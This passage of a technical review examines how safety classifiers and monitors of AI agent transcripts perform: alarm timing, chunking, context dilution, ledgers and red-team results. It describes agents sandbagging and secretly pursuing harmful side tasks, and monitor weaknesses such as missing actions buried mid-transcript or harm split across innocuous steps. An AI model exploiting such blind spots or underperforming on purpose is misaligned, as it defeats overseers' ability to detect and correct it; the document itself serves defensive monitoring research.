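Most streaming studies report how soon after the start of a response a guard raises an alarm. This measure rewards alarms raised before any harm has appeared. If 60 of 100 unsafe responses turn harmful within their first two sentences, a perfect guard would detect those 60 by that point, while a guard that looks only at the query and raises an alarm immediately would be credited with all 100.

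Lenin and colleagues found this shortcut in their own guard. They tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A guard that judges only the prompt gives both responses the same verdict and gets no pair right, while random guessing would get a quarter right. Their first version got 13.9% right.

This happens because only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its training data had any safe text before the harm, so the guard could score well in training without reading the response. The researchers then added 106,043 responses aimed at the guard's errors. About half of the unsafe ones turn harmful partway through. They retrained the guard and averaged the new weights with the original ones. On six benchmarks, average F1 rose from 72.8% to 83.6% and false alarms fell by 38%.

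The same doubt applies to other reports of early detection. The Streaming Content Monitor needed to see an average of 18% of a response to detect harm. Of the unsafe responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. SentGuard flagged 83.5% of unsafe WildGuardTest responses at the first boundary, although these responses average roughly 470 tokens. Many of them may be harmful from the start, but without labels showing where the harm begins, nobody can distinguish a quick detection from a correct guess based on the query.

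SentGuard's low false-alarm rate on StreamSafe is some evidence that it uses the response, since a guard based only on the query would flag many of the safe responses there. A better test would use StreamSafe's labels for where the harm begins. Yu and colleagues used these labels to build the training prefixes, but they measured detection from the first sentence of the response, not from the onset of harm.

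An alarm before harmful content begins can help predict what comes next. Sing Team (2026) tested this with the SingProbe probe in *SingProbe Technical Report*. The researchers took 500 queries with response prefixes labelled safe, recorded the probe's score at the end of each prefix and had the model write eight continuations. About 2% of continuations became unsafe in the group with the lowest scores and 43% in the group with the highest. Even in the highest group, stopping every response at that point would interrupt more safe continuations than unsafe ones, so a high score is a better reason to run a second check than to block the response.

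### Measuring from the onset

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared where classifiers raised alarms with where explicitly harmful content began. They chose 300 responses in which the unsafe parts were easy to locate, and human annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and the Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, tended to raise alarms before the marked content began.

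NExT-Guard's own alarms followed the distribution of onsets more closely. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Fang and colleagues selected about 32 features that were more active in unsafe examples than in safe ones. NExT-Guard adds up the weighted activity of these features at each token and needs no token labels.

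The comparison pools alarm positions across all 300 responses, so it doesn't show how far each alarm was from the onset in the same response. Early alarms are also partly consistent with Qwen Team's labels, which define onset as the point from which most continuations become unsafe. That point can come before the first explicitly harmful word. Whether an early alarm counts as a mistake depends on whether the operator wants to stop harmful text or predict it.

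A classifier with good timing can still raise many false alarms. In Alibaba AAIG's tests, NExT-Guard flagged an average of 44% of harmless responses to requests that sound harmful. This may not be its best performance, because the testers had no official settings and had to calibrate it themselves. They also built it on a general-purpose model instead of a guard model.

Sing Team built the benchmark SingStreamBench to test whether a guard avoids flagging a response before harm begins. The core set has 210 manually verified examples, and a larger version has 2,428. Some examples pair a harmful query with a refusal. Others put background information or a disclaimer before the harmful content, or mix one harmful question with several harmless ones. In others, the response begins like an unsafe one but continues safely. To mark where harm begins, a language model judged each response sentence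 by sentence, with all the preceding text as context, and stopped at the first unsafe sentence.

The team chose this method because they consider FineHarm's automatic word labels unreliable. They inspected the labels manually and found substantial noise, and the harm in a sentence often lies in the combination of words. For example, FineHarm's method would mark "yellow" and "house" as harmful in "It is the yellow house at 9 Quay Street". A sentence-level onset avoids that problem, but it can't show whether a guard reacted to the right word within the sentence.

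Sing Team measured AUC for whole responses and for tokens, comparing tokens in unsafe stretches with tokens in safe ones. The four probes below use the same base model and training data:

| Detector | Whole-response AUC, SingStreamBench | Token AUC, SingStreamBench | Token AUC, FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 0.962 | 0.868 | 0.955 |
| Probe with equal token weights | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.947 |
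| Probe trained with Kelp's method | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.951 |
| Probe with Cunningham and colleagues' weighted loss | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.955 |

Kelp's method was best at recognising unsafe responses but worst of the four probes at ranking their tokens. A developer who tested only whole responses would have picked Kelp's method. All four probes were trained on whole-response labels, yet they ranked tokens in SingStreamBench better than Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained on token labels. The training data also differed, so the labels may not explain the result.

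SingProbe's lead over the weighted loss is too small to be strong evidence, and it reverses on the larger version of the benchmark. On FineHarm, all five detectors are within a percentage point of each other. AUC also doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold, so these figures don't show how often a guard would interrupt a safe response or how many words would pass before a correct alarm. An operator would need to know the share of alarms that come before the harmful passage starts, the delay when they come after, and how many harmful passages are missed, all at the same false-alarm rate.

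### Code, lists and tables

Punctuation is a poor guide to meaning outside ordinary prose. SentGuard's splitter has no special rules for abbreviations, decimals, web addresses or code, so it would cut "0.5 mg" after the zero and an address such as 192.168.0.1 in three places. These extra cuts lead to more checks on fragments, which sentence-level checking was supposed to prevent.

Other text has too few cuts. A bulleted list or a shell script may run for dozens of lines without a comma or full stop. Unless the developer adds a length limit, the buffer would hold it all as one sentence, and the user would see nothing until the next punctuation mark. When the splitter makes training prefixes, it also leaves out any text after the last punctuation mark, so a command at the end of an answer may not appear in any prefix.

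Developers could instead cut at line breaks, table rows or complete program statements, with a token limit as a fallback. PGuard avoids the problem by reporting a score every ten tokens, whatever the text contains. Its training labels cover segments, and it learns from positions near the end of each segment, where the meaning is more complete.

There is little evidence about which method works best on such text. SingStreamBench draws much of its material from chat datasets and marks onsets at sentence boundaries. Sing Team ran guards on answers to MBPP, a set of programming problems, and neither SingProbe nor Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged any of them. This suggests that false alarms are uncommon on simple code, but it doesn't test whether the guards can find one harmful command in a long script.

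### Verdicts and computation per response

More verdicts don't necessarily require more computation. Qwen3Guard-Stream keeps its internal results from earlier tokens, so it processes each new token once. A response-level guard that starts again at every check has to reread everything. If it checks a response of *N* tokens every *c* tokens, it reads about

N(N/c + 1)/2

tokens in total. The table leaves out the query, the instructions and the text of the verdicts:

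| Method | Verdicts, 160-token response | Tokens read | Verdicts, 10,000-token response | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 1 | 160 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Check every 32 tokens, rereading the prefix | 5 | 480 | 313 | about 1.6 million |
| Check every 10 tokens, rereading the prefix | 16 | 1,360 | 1,000 | about 5 million |
| Check every token, keeping earlier results | 160 | 160 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

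Qwen Team used the 32-token method to simulate streaming with its response-level guard and found it much slower than the token-level version. A sentence-level guard can also keep earlier results, which avoids most of the rereading, but SentGuard still has to write out each verdict, using up to 64 tokens including the evidence.

Yu and colleagues timed SentGuard on 160-token responses, with 16 checks per response. A check took 36 milliseconds on average, so stopping the main model for each one would add 576 milliseconds to the user's wait. Because SentGuard works while the main model writes the next piece, the added delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, it was about 100 milliseconds, because the main model finished each piece before SentGuard finished its check. In longer responses, checks would take longer as the prefix grew.

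HaloGuard 2.0, the token-level guard of Lenin and colleagues, takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when it monitors 64 responses at once, or about 59 milliseconds for 160 tokens. It has 0.8 billion parameters, compared with SentGuard's 4 billion, so the difference in processing time isn't due to the unit alone. Probes add even less delay. SingProbe added less than 0.5% to the time between tokens, and PGuard reduced the output speed of a 122-billion-parameter model by at most 2.3%.

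Scoring adds so little overhead that a developer can score every token and still release text one sentence at a time. The user would then not see the start of a harmful sentence while the guard waited for a second or fourth suspicious token. This keeps the main benefit of SentGuard's buffer without requiring a sentence-level classifier.

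## Do agent transcripts need to be monitored in pieces?

Long transcripts probably need to be monitored in pieces. Language models that read a whole transcript miss more dangerous actions as the transcript gets longer, and in one small experiment, scoring transcripts in pieces caught many of the actions that had been missed. Transcripts are also easier to split than prose, because the log already records where each message and action begins and ends.

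### Steps, phases and tool output

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats a transcript as a series of steps, each with a thought, an action and a result. For example, a coding agent might make a guess about a bug, run a test and get the test's output. A step is usually a better unit than a single message because a cut between messages can separate a command from the output that shows whether it worked.

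A task phase is a series of steps with one purpose, such as planning an experiment or writing it up. The log doesn't mark phases, so a person or a model has to decide where each one begins. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that numbers each agent output as a turn, then uses a language model to group the turns into phases with labels the analyst defined in advance. In the paper's example, an agent and its sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens on a machine-learning research task. The sub-agents produced 89% of those tokens, so a monitor that read only the main agent's messages would skip most of the work.

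Agents write little of the text in a coding transcript. In the sessions that *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) examines, tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation by bytes, and the assistant's text made up 12.7%. Three quarters of the tool output came from files the agent opened. A single long test run can add 30,000 tokens, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026).

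Harmful text may make up only a tiny share of an agent transcript. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that in an average step of a Claude coding session, the model had 194,361 tokens of earlier text in its context and wrote 690. Even if all 690 were harmful, they would be only about 0.4% of the text so far. A 50-token harmful command would be 0.01% of a 500,000-token transcript.

Removing all tool output would raise that share about fivefold, but the monitor would lose the results that often show whether an action did any damage.

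### Recall after 800,000 tokens

In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger used Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to monitor transcripts. The prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact, and each model had to start its reply with "true" or "false".

Martin and Roger ran two kinds of test. In the easier one, they added an obviously malicious command to a real, harmless coding session. In the harder one, they took MonitorBench transcripts in which a coding agent disables a firewall, and placed harmless sessions before them or on both sides.

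The three models missed the MonitorBench actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. These ratios don't show which monitor is best, because a thirtyfold increase could take misses from 1% to 30%, and a twofold increase from 40% to 80%. The obvious commands also became harder to detect, and no model caught all of them in the longer transcripts.

Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate precisely. They therefore trust comparisons of one model at different lengths more than comparisons between models. Even for a single model, some of the lost recall may reflect a drift towards answering "false" to everything, as happened with most guard models. The models give only yes-or-no answers, so there is no score to distinguish this drift from a real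 loss of ability.

Monitors detected dangerous actions least often in the middle of a transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before a MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught 5% of the dangerous actions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also had lower recall than on short transcripts, but the drop was much smaller.

More reasoning usually improved recall, but Opus 4.6 did not use the extra reasoning budget when given a larger one. GPT-5.4 did reason more, but its recall did not improve when the harmless activity came before the MonitorBench transcript.

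An average over models can also hide large differences. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes tests of seven monitors on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors had enough information to decide, their average accuracy declined smoothly as transcripts got longer, but no single monitor followed that curve. Two that were nearly perfect on short transcripts were barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short transcripts did not predict this drop. A developer therefore has to test the specific model that will be used as the monitor, on transcripts as long as those it will have to read.

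### Repeated checks and reminders

One remedy is to check the transcript several times as it grows. Martin and Roger cut the transcript off after an action, gave the monitor everything up to that point, and repeated this at later actions. The monitor caught more dangerous actions when checks were more frequent, because each dangerous action was then near the end of the text in at least one check.

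Repeated checks change the action's position but do little to reduce dilution, because a check right after the action still includes all the harmless text before it. In the 800,000-token test, the dangerous transcript came last, yet the monitors missed it far more often than they did without the padding. So repeated checks should help most with obvious commands, which the models could usually identify when the transcript ended right after them.

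As with guards that reread a growing response, repeated checks require much more reading. Suppose a 500,000-token transcript has 500 evenly spaced actions:

| Method | Verdicts | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 1 | 0.5 million |
| Everything so far, after every 50 actions | 10 | 2.8 million |
| Everything so far, after every 10 actions | 50 | 12.8 million |
| Everything so far, after every action | 500 | 125 million |
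| Separate pieces of 10 actions each | 50 | 0.5 million |

A monitor could avoid most of the rereading by caching earlier results. Coding agents already do this, and in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, 93.5% of their input came from the cache. Each check can also raise a false alarm, although successive checks will often make the same errors because they cover nearly the same text.

Reminders take less compute. Martin and Roger inserted a note after every tool call telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. If each note took 30 tokens, 500 of them would lengthen the transcript in the example by only 3%. The reminders helped with the obvious commands but not with the MonitorBench cases that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Perhaps the monitor only has to notice an obvious command, while in the firewall cases it must also work out whether the task justified the change.

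Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with synthetic one-line attacks. Recall improved greatly on the test with inserted commands, which resembled the training data, but did not improve by a statistically significant amount on MonitorBench transcripts with harmless text added in front. Training on artificial logs, such as records of company spending with rules about who needs approval, helped slightly with inserted commands and made the MonitorBench results worse. The first kind of training may simply have taught the model to notice commands that look out of place.

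### Twenty messages at a time

Scoring each piece separately removes the distant text altogether. In August 2026, a 30-hour research project tested this on MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts from the evaluation organisation METR. The test used 553 transcripts of at most 150,000 tokens. The agent was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability) in 260 of them, and the other 293 were harmless.

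GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 consecutive messages. For the chunked version, the transcript's score was its highest chunk score. A score of 50 or higher raised an alarm. METR had instructed the agent to sandbag in most of the sandbagging transcripts, so the project removed the message with that instruction before scoring.

| Behaviour | Transcripts | Whole-transcript misses that chunking recovered |
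|---|---|---|
| Solving only part of the task | about 50 | about 93% |
| Imitating a weaker model | about 50 | about 86% |
| Refusing the task | about 50 | about 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | about 50 | few |
| Reasoning about needless aspects of the task | 53 | none |
| Giving up early | 17 | none |

The chunked monitor did better on all but one of the transcripts where the two verdicts differed. This gain didn't come from flagging transcripts indiscriminately, because the monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless ones. Its true false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 1%.

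GPT-4.1 mini accepts up to a million tokens, and in OpenAI's tests it could retrieve a planted fact from anywhere in a text that long. Its failures on transcripts of at most 150,000 tokens suggest that retrieving a stated fact is a poor test of a monitor's ability to judge behaviour.

Chunking may have worked best where the evidence was concentrated in a few neighbouring messages, but the project did not measure this. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because both monitors found more of the refusals in longer transcripts, whereas dilution would have made them find fewer.

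In the last two categories, both monitors missed every case and gave scores near 0, so a somewhat lower threshold would not have helped. Giving up early was the only sandbagging category where the behaviour was unprompted. All the measured gains therefore come from agents that were following instructions to underperform, and may not carry over to unprompted behaviour. The project also tried only one small monitor, one chunk size and one threshold.

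Chunks with the same number of messages can differ in length. If ten messages in a twenty-message chunk are tool results of about 2,000 tokens each, roughly the average for an opened file, the chunk has over 20,000 tokens, and a 50-token command makes up less than 0.25% of it. One long test result could more than double the chunk's length. A developer could limit the tokens per chunk while keeping each action with its result, and split only results that exceed the limit on their own.

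### Harmless transcripts that look suspicious

Long transcripts can also make a monitor too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened transcripts from a task in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. The agent's assigned task was to work out from a user's emails how much she owed her friends, then pay them. Claude monitors rated how suspicious each transcript was from 1 to 5.

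Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors could give harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores of harmful and harmless transcripts became almost equal above 50,000 tokens. Guard models, by contrast, mostly became more likely to call texts safe as length increased. A threshold chosen on short transcripts may therefore be too high or too low for long ones.

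Yang and colleagues then split the work into two stages. One model extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger, and another judged the ledger without reading the transcript. For most kinds of violation, the difference between the averages rose above 1.5 points at the longest lengths.

The comparison gives the ledger an advantage, because its instructions told the first model which kind of violation to look for. The ordinary monitor had only a general instruction, which also said that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, even though some of the violations were payments to someone other than the person the user had named.

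*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, in which a model wrote the ledger before anyone had chosen the rules to check. Gemma-4-12B summarised each transcript in about 1,100 tokens, then checked rules such as "no email to an address the user never mentioned" using either the ledger or the full transcript. They tested eight sets of rules on 900 transcripts. AUC was significantly higher with the ledger on four sets and not significantly different on the other four.

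Writing down the facts before judging them may matter more than shortening the text. Shorter input probably isn't the main reason for the ledger's gains, because the largest gains came on transcripts typically under 4,000 tokens, where dilution should be mild. On SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, AUC was 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 with the full transcript, but the full-transcript reader's AUC rose to 0.772 when it first had to list the relevant actions.

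A ledger can save computation if there are several rules to check. For eight rules, writing and reading the ledger took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per SHADE-Arena transcript, compared with 240,000 for rereading the transcript for each rule. For a single rule, the ledger took slightly more tokens than reading the transcript once. The model that writes the ledger still has to read the whole transcript, and anything it leaves out is unavailable to every later check. Ledgers missed evidence in long tool outputs and in the contents of messages.

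### Finding the step that went wrong

After an alarm, someone has to find the relevant step. Research on failed agent runs has compared ways to do this, though the errors are mostly ordinary mistakes. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three human experts had marked the step where it occurred.

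GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error (binary search). The short logs had at most 10 steps and the long ones between 5 and 130. In some tests, GPT-4o also received the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Method | Exact step, short logs, answer given | Short logs, no answer | Long logs, answer given | Long logs, no answer | Tokens per long log |
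|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | – |
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

Without the answer, every method did worse than random guessing on the short logs. On the long logs, the methods differed by at most three logs out of fewer than sixty, so their ranking means little. GPT-4o did best on long logs, at 12.3%, when it first read everything to identify the responsible agent and then checked only that agent's steps. This method used about 149,000 tokens per log. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored slightly higher, at 13.8%, with step-by-step reading alone.

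Step-by-step reading lost the most accuracy as logs grew, possibly because one false alarm before the real error ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it has a 63% chance of reaching an error at step 10, but only a 5% chance of reaching one at step 60. Binary search has a similar weakness because every choice must be right. A 128-step log needs seven choices, and if each is right 80% of the time, the search succeeds only 21% of the time.

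Reading the whole log at once scores higher than step-by-step reading if near misses count, but this is weak evidence that it finds the right region. On the long logs, it came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading. A random guess could come that close up to 46% of the time, because the target is eleven steps wide.

Step-by-step reading remained unreliable with a newer model. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-4o found the exact failure step in 8.9% of cases when reading step by step and 2.1% when reading the whole transcript at once. GPT-5.1 found it in 1.3% of cases step by step and 3.3% all at once. A structured method that collects several possible failures before choosing among them reached about 30% with either model, so delaying the choice may help more than changing how much of the transcript the model reads at a time.

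*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee et al., 2026) tested newer models that use tools to open selected parts of a log. After its first answer, each model received three more prompts to challenge its conclusion and look for evidence it had not yet examined. On 50 failed runs with a median of 286,000 tokens, this raised Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.471 to 0.608, compared with 0.479 when the prompts only asked it to reconsider. For GPT-5.5, both kinds of prompt raised F1 from 0.356 to 0.569, so the instruction to search gave no additional improvement.

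On logs with a median of 2,400 tokens, the extra searching lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%. The first reading had already covered nearly everything, and further prompts mostly pushed the model to change its answer. On all three sets of long logs, accuracy still fell as the logs got longer, even for Opus 4.8 with the extra searches.

Simply repeating the judgement did not help either. On logs with a median of 100,000 tokens, a majority vote over four independent answers lowered Opus 4.8's score from 0.482 to 0.430, while four rounds of searching raised it to 0.543. Over those rounds, the amount of distinct text the model had read grew only from about 20,000 to 24,000 tokens, so it left most of a typical log unread. That may be acceptable when a run has visibly failed, because the model can start its search from the failure. A safety monitor often has no such clue and could miss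 a harmful command in the part it never reads. A monitor that scores every chunk at least reads the whole transcript.

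## What is lost when a passage is judged without its context?

A classifier that reads a passage alone can flag a harmless passage because the text that explains it is somewhere else, and it can miss harm that comes only from several passages in combination. A second check can correct a false alarm, but missed harm produces no suspicious score to trigger that check.

### Harmless parts and harmful wholes

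Suppose a bank asks a model for a leaflet about fraud. One line reads "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the £2 fee within the hour." The next line tells customers to delete any message like that. A window containing only the first line looks like a scam, although the leaflet is plainly a warning.

Philosophers and linguists distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and the leaflet only mentions the scam. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) links many errors of hate speech and misinformation classifiers to failing to make this distinction. Such a classifier may censor people who quote an insult to object to it. Training data is one likely cause. Researchers often collect examples by searching for words that occur in harmful text, and earlier work found quotations wrongly labelled as harmful in the resulting datasets. A classifier that learns from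 those labels could repeat the mistake even when it reads the whole text.

More context doesn't always prevent false alarms on harmless security questions. The probes and prompted models that Kramár and colleagues tested were given the complete prompt. They flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of ordinary short prompts, but between 4.7% and 25.5% of short harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a well-known past breach.

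For the second mistake, suppose a company asks a model to summarise an anonymous staff survey. The classifier scores each sentence alone, and the model might write either of these summaries:

| Summary | Sentence scores | Mean | Maximum | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 14 came from the only employee who works nights. Reply 14 accuses the manager of drinking on duty. | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Exposes the employee |
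| Reply 14 came from the only employee who works nights. Reply 15 accuses the manager of drinking on duty. | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Exposes nobody |

Without the first sentence, the classifier has no basis for scoring an accusation in reply 14 differently from one in reply 15. Both summaries therefore produce the same two scores, and any pooling rule, such as a mean or a maximum, returns the same result for both. Any threshold that catches the harmful summary also flags the harmless one. Multiple-instance learning usually assumes that a harmful text has at least one harmful part, but neither part of the harmful summary is harmful on its own.

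Overlapping windows solve the problem only if some window contains both sentences. If they are 3,000 words apart, no 500-word window will.

### Tasks split into ordinary-looking steps

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, tested guard models on harm spread over several steps. Each of their 2,653 cases has a harmful goal and a series of instructions for an agent that operates a computer. The researchers designed each step to look like ordinary work. They gave four guards the first step, then the first two together, and so on, and recorded how often each guard labelled the text unsafe:

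| Guard model | First step | First two | First three | First four (longer cases only) | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 35.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 22.2% | 16.2% |

No guard flagged more than 5% of cases from the first step alone, which is hardly a failure, since a first step that looks harmless may well be harmless on its own. More worryingly, every guard still missed at least 73% of cases with all the steps. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard did about equally badly, so Feng and colleagues suspect the training data rather than model size.

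Llama Guard flagged 35.0% of cases at four steps and 27.0% with all steps, but the table doesn't show that adding steps made detection worse, because the two rates cover different cases. The four-step rate includes only the 1,296 cases with four or more steps, while the all-steps rate also includes shorter ones. If steps after the fourth made no difference, Llama Guard would have to have flagged about 19% of the shorter cases to produce the overall rate of 27.0%.

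Joining the steps probably helps. If each of the four steps independently had the same 4.1% chance as the first of setting off Llama Guard, scoring them separately under the OR rule would flag about 15% of cases. The same calculation gives 3% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Both guards flagged far more when they read the four steps together. But later steps may look more suspicious than first steps even when read alone, and the researchers didn't score them separately. The test also used only harmful cases, so we can't tell how many harmless tasks the guards would flag from equally long descriptions.

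These guards read only descriptions of the tasks, not records of what an agent did. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash read records of one agent model's runs in three software frameworks. It judged 23% to 34% of the runs harmful after the first step and 43% to 64% after all steps. The records may contain evidence that the descriptions lack, but Gemini also had the advantage of being told the harmful goal.

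In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave guards the complete record of each run, including commands, file changes and tool output. The table covers runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which are consistent with a set of 195 harmful and 68 safe runs.

| Classifier reading the whole run | Harmful runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
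|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, trained on whole runs | 91.3% | 38% |
| AgentDoG, a guard made for agents | 60.5% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 53.3% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 85.1% | 57% |

Qwen3Guard had all the context and still caught only two of the 195 harmful runs, so supplying context isn't enough if a guard hasn't been trained to use it. Training on whole runs greatly raised recall, but it also increased the number of safe runs flagged from one to 26. Many of the safe runs are probably ones in which the agent refused or failed to complete a harmful task. Those could reasonably look suspicious, and a guard might raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary work.

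### Adding the request and nearby text

A developer can keep short windows and attach some context to each one. The user's request is a natural choice because it is usually short and often explains the purpose of the text. In the fraud example, the words "write a leaflet that warns our customers" would make it clear that the passage is meant as a warning.

However, a classifier can't judge the request in place of the response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a classifier that reads only prompts has to reject every prompt that could produce harm from any model, even though one model may refuse where another complies. The study's method runs a small classifier at a few points while the model writes its response, so the system can judge what the model is actually doing.

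Including the request would not help in the staff survey example, because both summaries answer the same request. The classifier needs the earlier sentence. The guard of Yu and colleagues has that sentence because it reads the full response so far, but in long responses this dilutes the harmful passage again. Attaching a limited amount of text to each window is a compromise. A 100-token harmful passage makes up 20% of a 512-token window. With a 200-token request and 300 tokens of preceding text added, it makes up 10%. With 5,000 tokens added, it makes up less than 2%.

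Text after the passage can matter too. The leaflet's warning comes after the fake message, so a streaming guard that uses only earlier text as context might stop the leaflet before the warning appears. If the system holds back a sentence or two, the guard can process the warning first, but the output is slightly delayed. A classifier that checks finished text can include text on both sides of the passage.

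In chat moderation, too, the same message can be harmless in one conversation and unsafe in another. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of an online gaming platform, therefore groups messages into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines. The blocks are fairly short partly because language models tend to neglect the middle of long texts. Fifty lines preserve most of an exchange, but a pattern that develops over several hundred lines would still be split across blocks.

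Added context can also mislead a guard. She et al. added harmless documents to the user's query, which made guards change some of their verdicts on responses. They checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For four of the five guards, documents related to the query caused more changes than random ones, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, so the text that seems most worth including may also be the most distracting. Telling the guards about the added context helped only a little, and so did having them reason for longer.

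That experiment measures how much context hurts detection but not how much it helps, because nothing in the documents should have changed a verdict. The same is true of the test in which Chen and colleagues raised recall by hiding the filler, because their passages were harmful by themselves. In a text like the survey summary, hiding all but one sentence would remove the evidence. To choose how much context to attach, a developer would need a test set that includes passages that are harmful by themselves, passages that are harmful only in context, and harmless quotations and warnings.

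### Remembering earlier parts

A system can keep a short record of earlier text instead of rereading it, like the ledgers for agent transcripts. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a safety system for agents that use tools. The original version judges each turn of a session separately. The researchers then added a record of four things: which sensitive information the session has exposed, which permissions the agent has gained, the number of unsafe attempts, and the total cost so far.

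They tested the system with and without memory on 120 sessions that they had written themselves. Without memory, it caught none of the 95 harmful sessions at the critical turn. With memory, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on the 25 harmless sessions. Judging each turn separately can therefore fail completely when no single turn is harmful. The perfect score with memory is less informative, because the four kinds of harmful session closely match the items that the system remembers. The system could miss a pattern that depended on anything else. With only 25 harmless sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%.

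A written summary can record things that nobody planned for. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors the use of models that operate a computer. One model call condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. A second call combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on the overall pattern, with references to typical interactions that a human can check.

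One example is a user who asks the model to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Each click looks the same in both cases, and only the pattern across many interactions distinguishes testing from fraud. A score for each interaction would discard the details needed to see that pattern, while a summary can keep them.

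Human raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Those rates should be high enough for detecting a click farm, because a pattern repeated hundreds of times would still be visible if a few summaries were bad. They are less reassuring for harm that depends on one detail. If a summary of the survey left out that only one employee works nights, the second model could not detect that the accusation exposes anyone. Sumers and colleagues also compared the final harm ratings with human judgements, but they published no recall or false-alarm rate for the whole system.

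### One classifier for the request and the response

The best evidence from a working chatbot comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's input and a smaller one that read only the model's output. They replaced both with a single classifier that reads the input, then checks the response in batches as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. The new classifier is the same kind of model as the old input classifier and needed no special training for this task.

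Paid testers tried to get eight questions about weapons answered in detail. The researchers counted a serious failure when one approach got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. These are the results for that change and for the two cascades that followed:

| System | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 test queries | Refusals in ordinary use | Computation relative to first system |
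|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Reading the request and response together roughly halved both refusals and serious failures per query. In a million ordinary exchanges, the new classifier would refuse 380 instead of 730. Changing the threshold would normally lower one of the two rates and raise the other, so the new classifier seems better at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

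The evidence on failures is weak. If the two systems were equally likely to fail, two or fewer of the fifteen failures would still occur in the second test about 25% of the time. Besides using context, the new classifier used a larger model to check responses and protected a different chatbot. Some of the drop in refusals may also come from having one classifier instead of two, since each classifier can separately refuse a harmless request.

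### A cheap screen before a wider look

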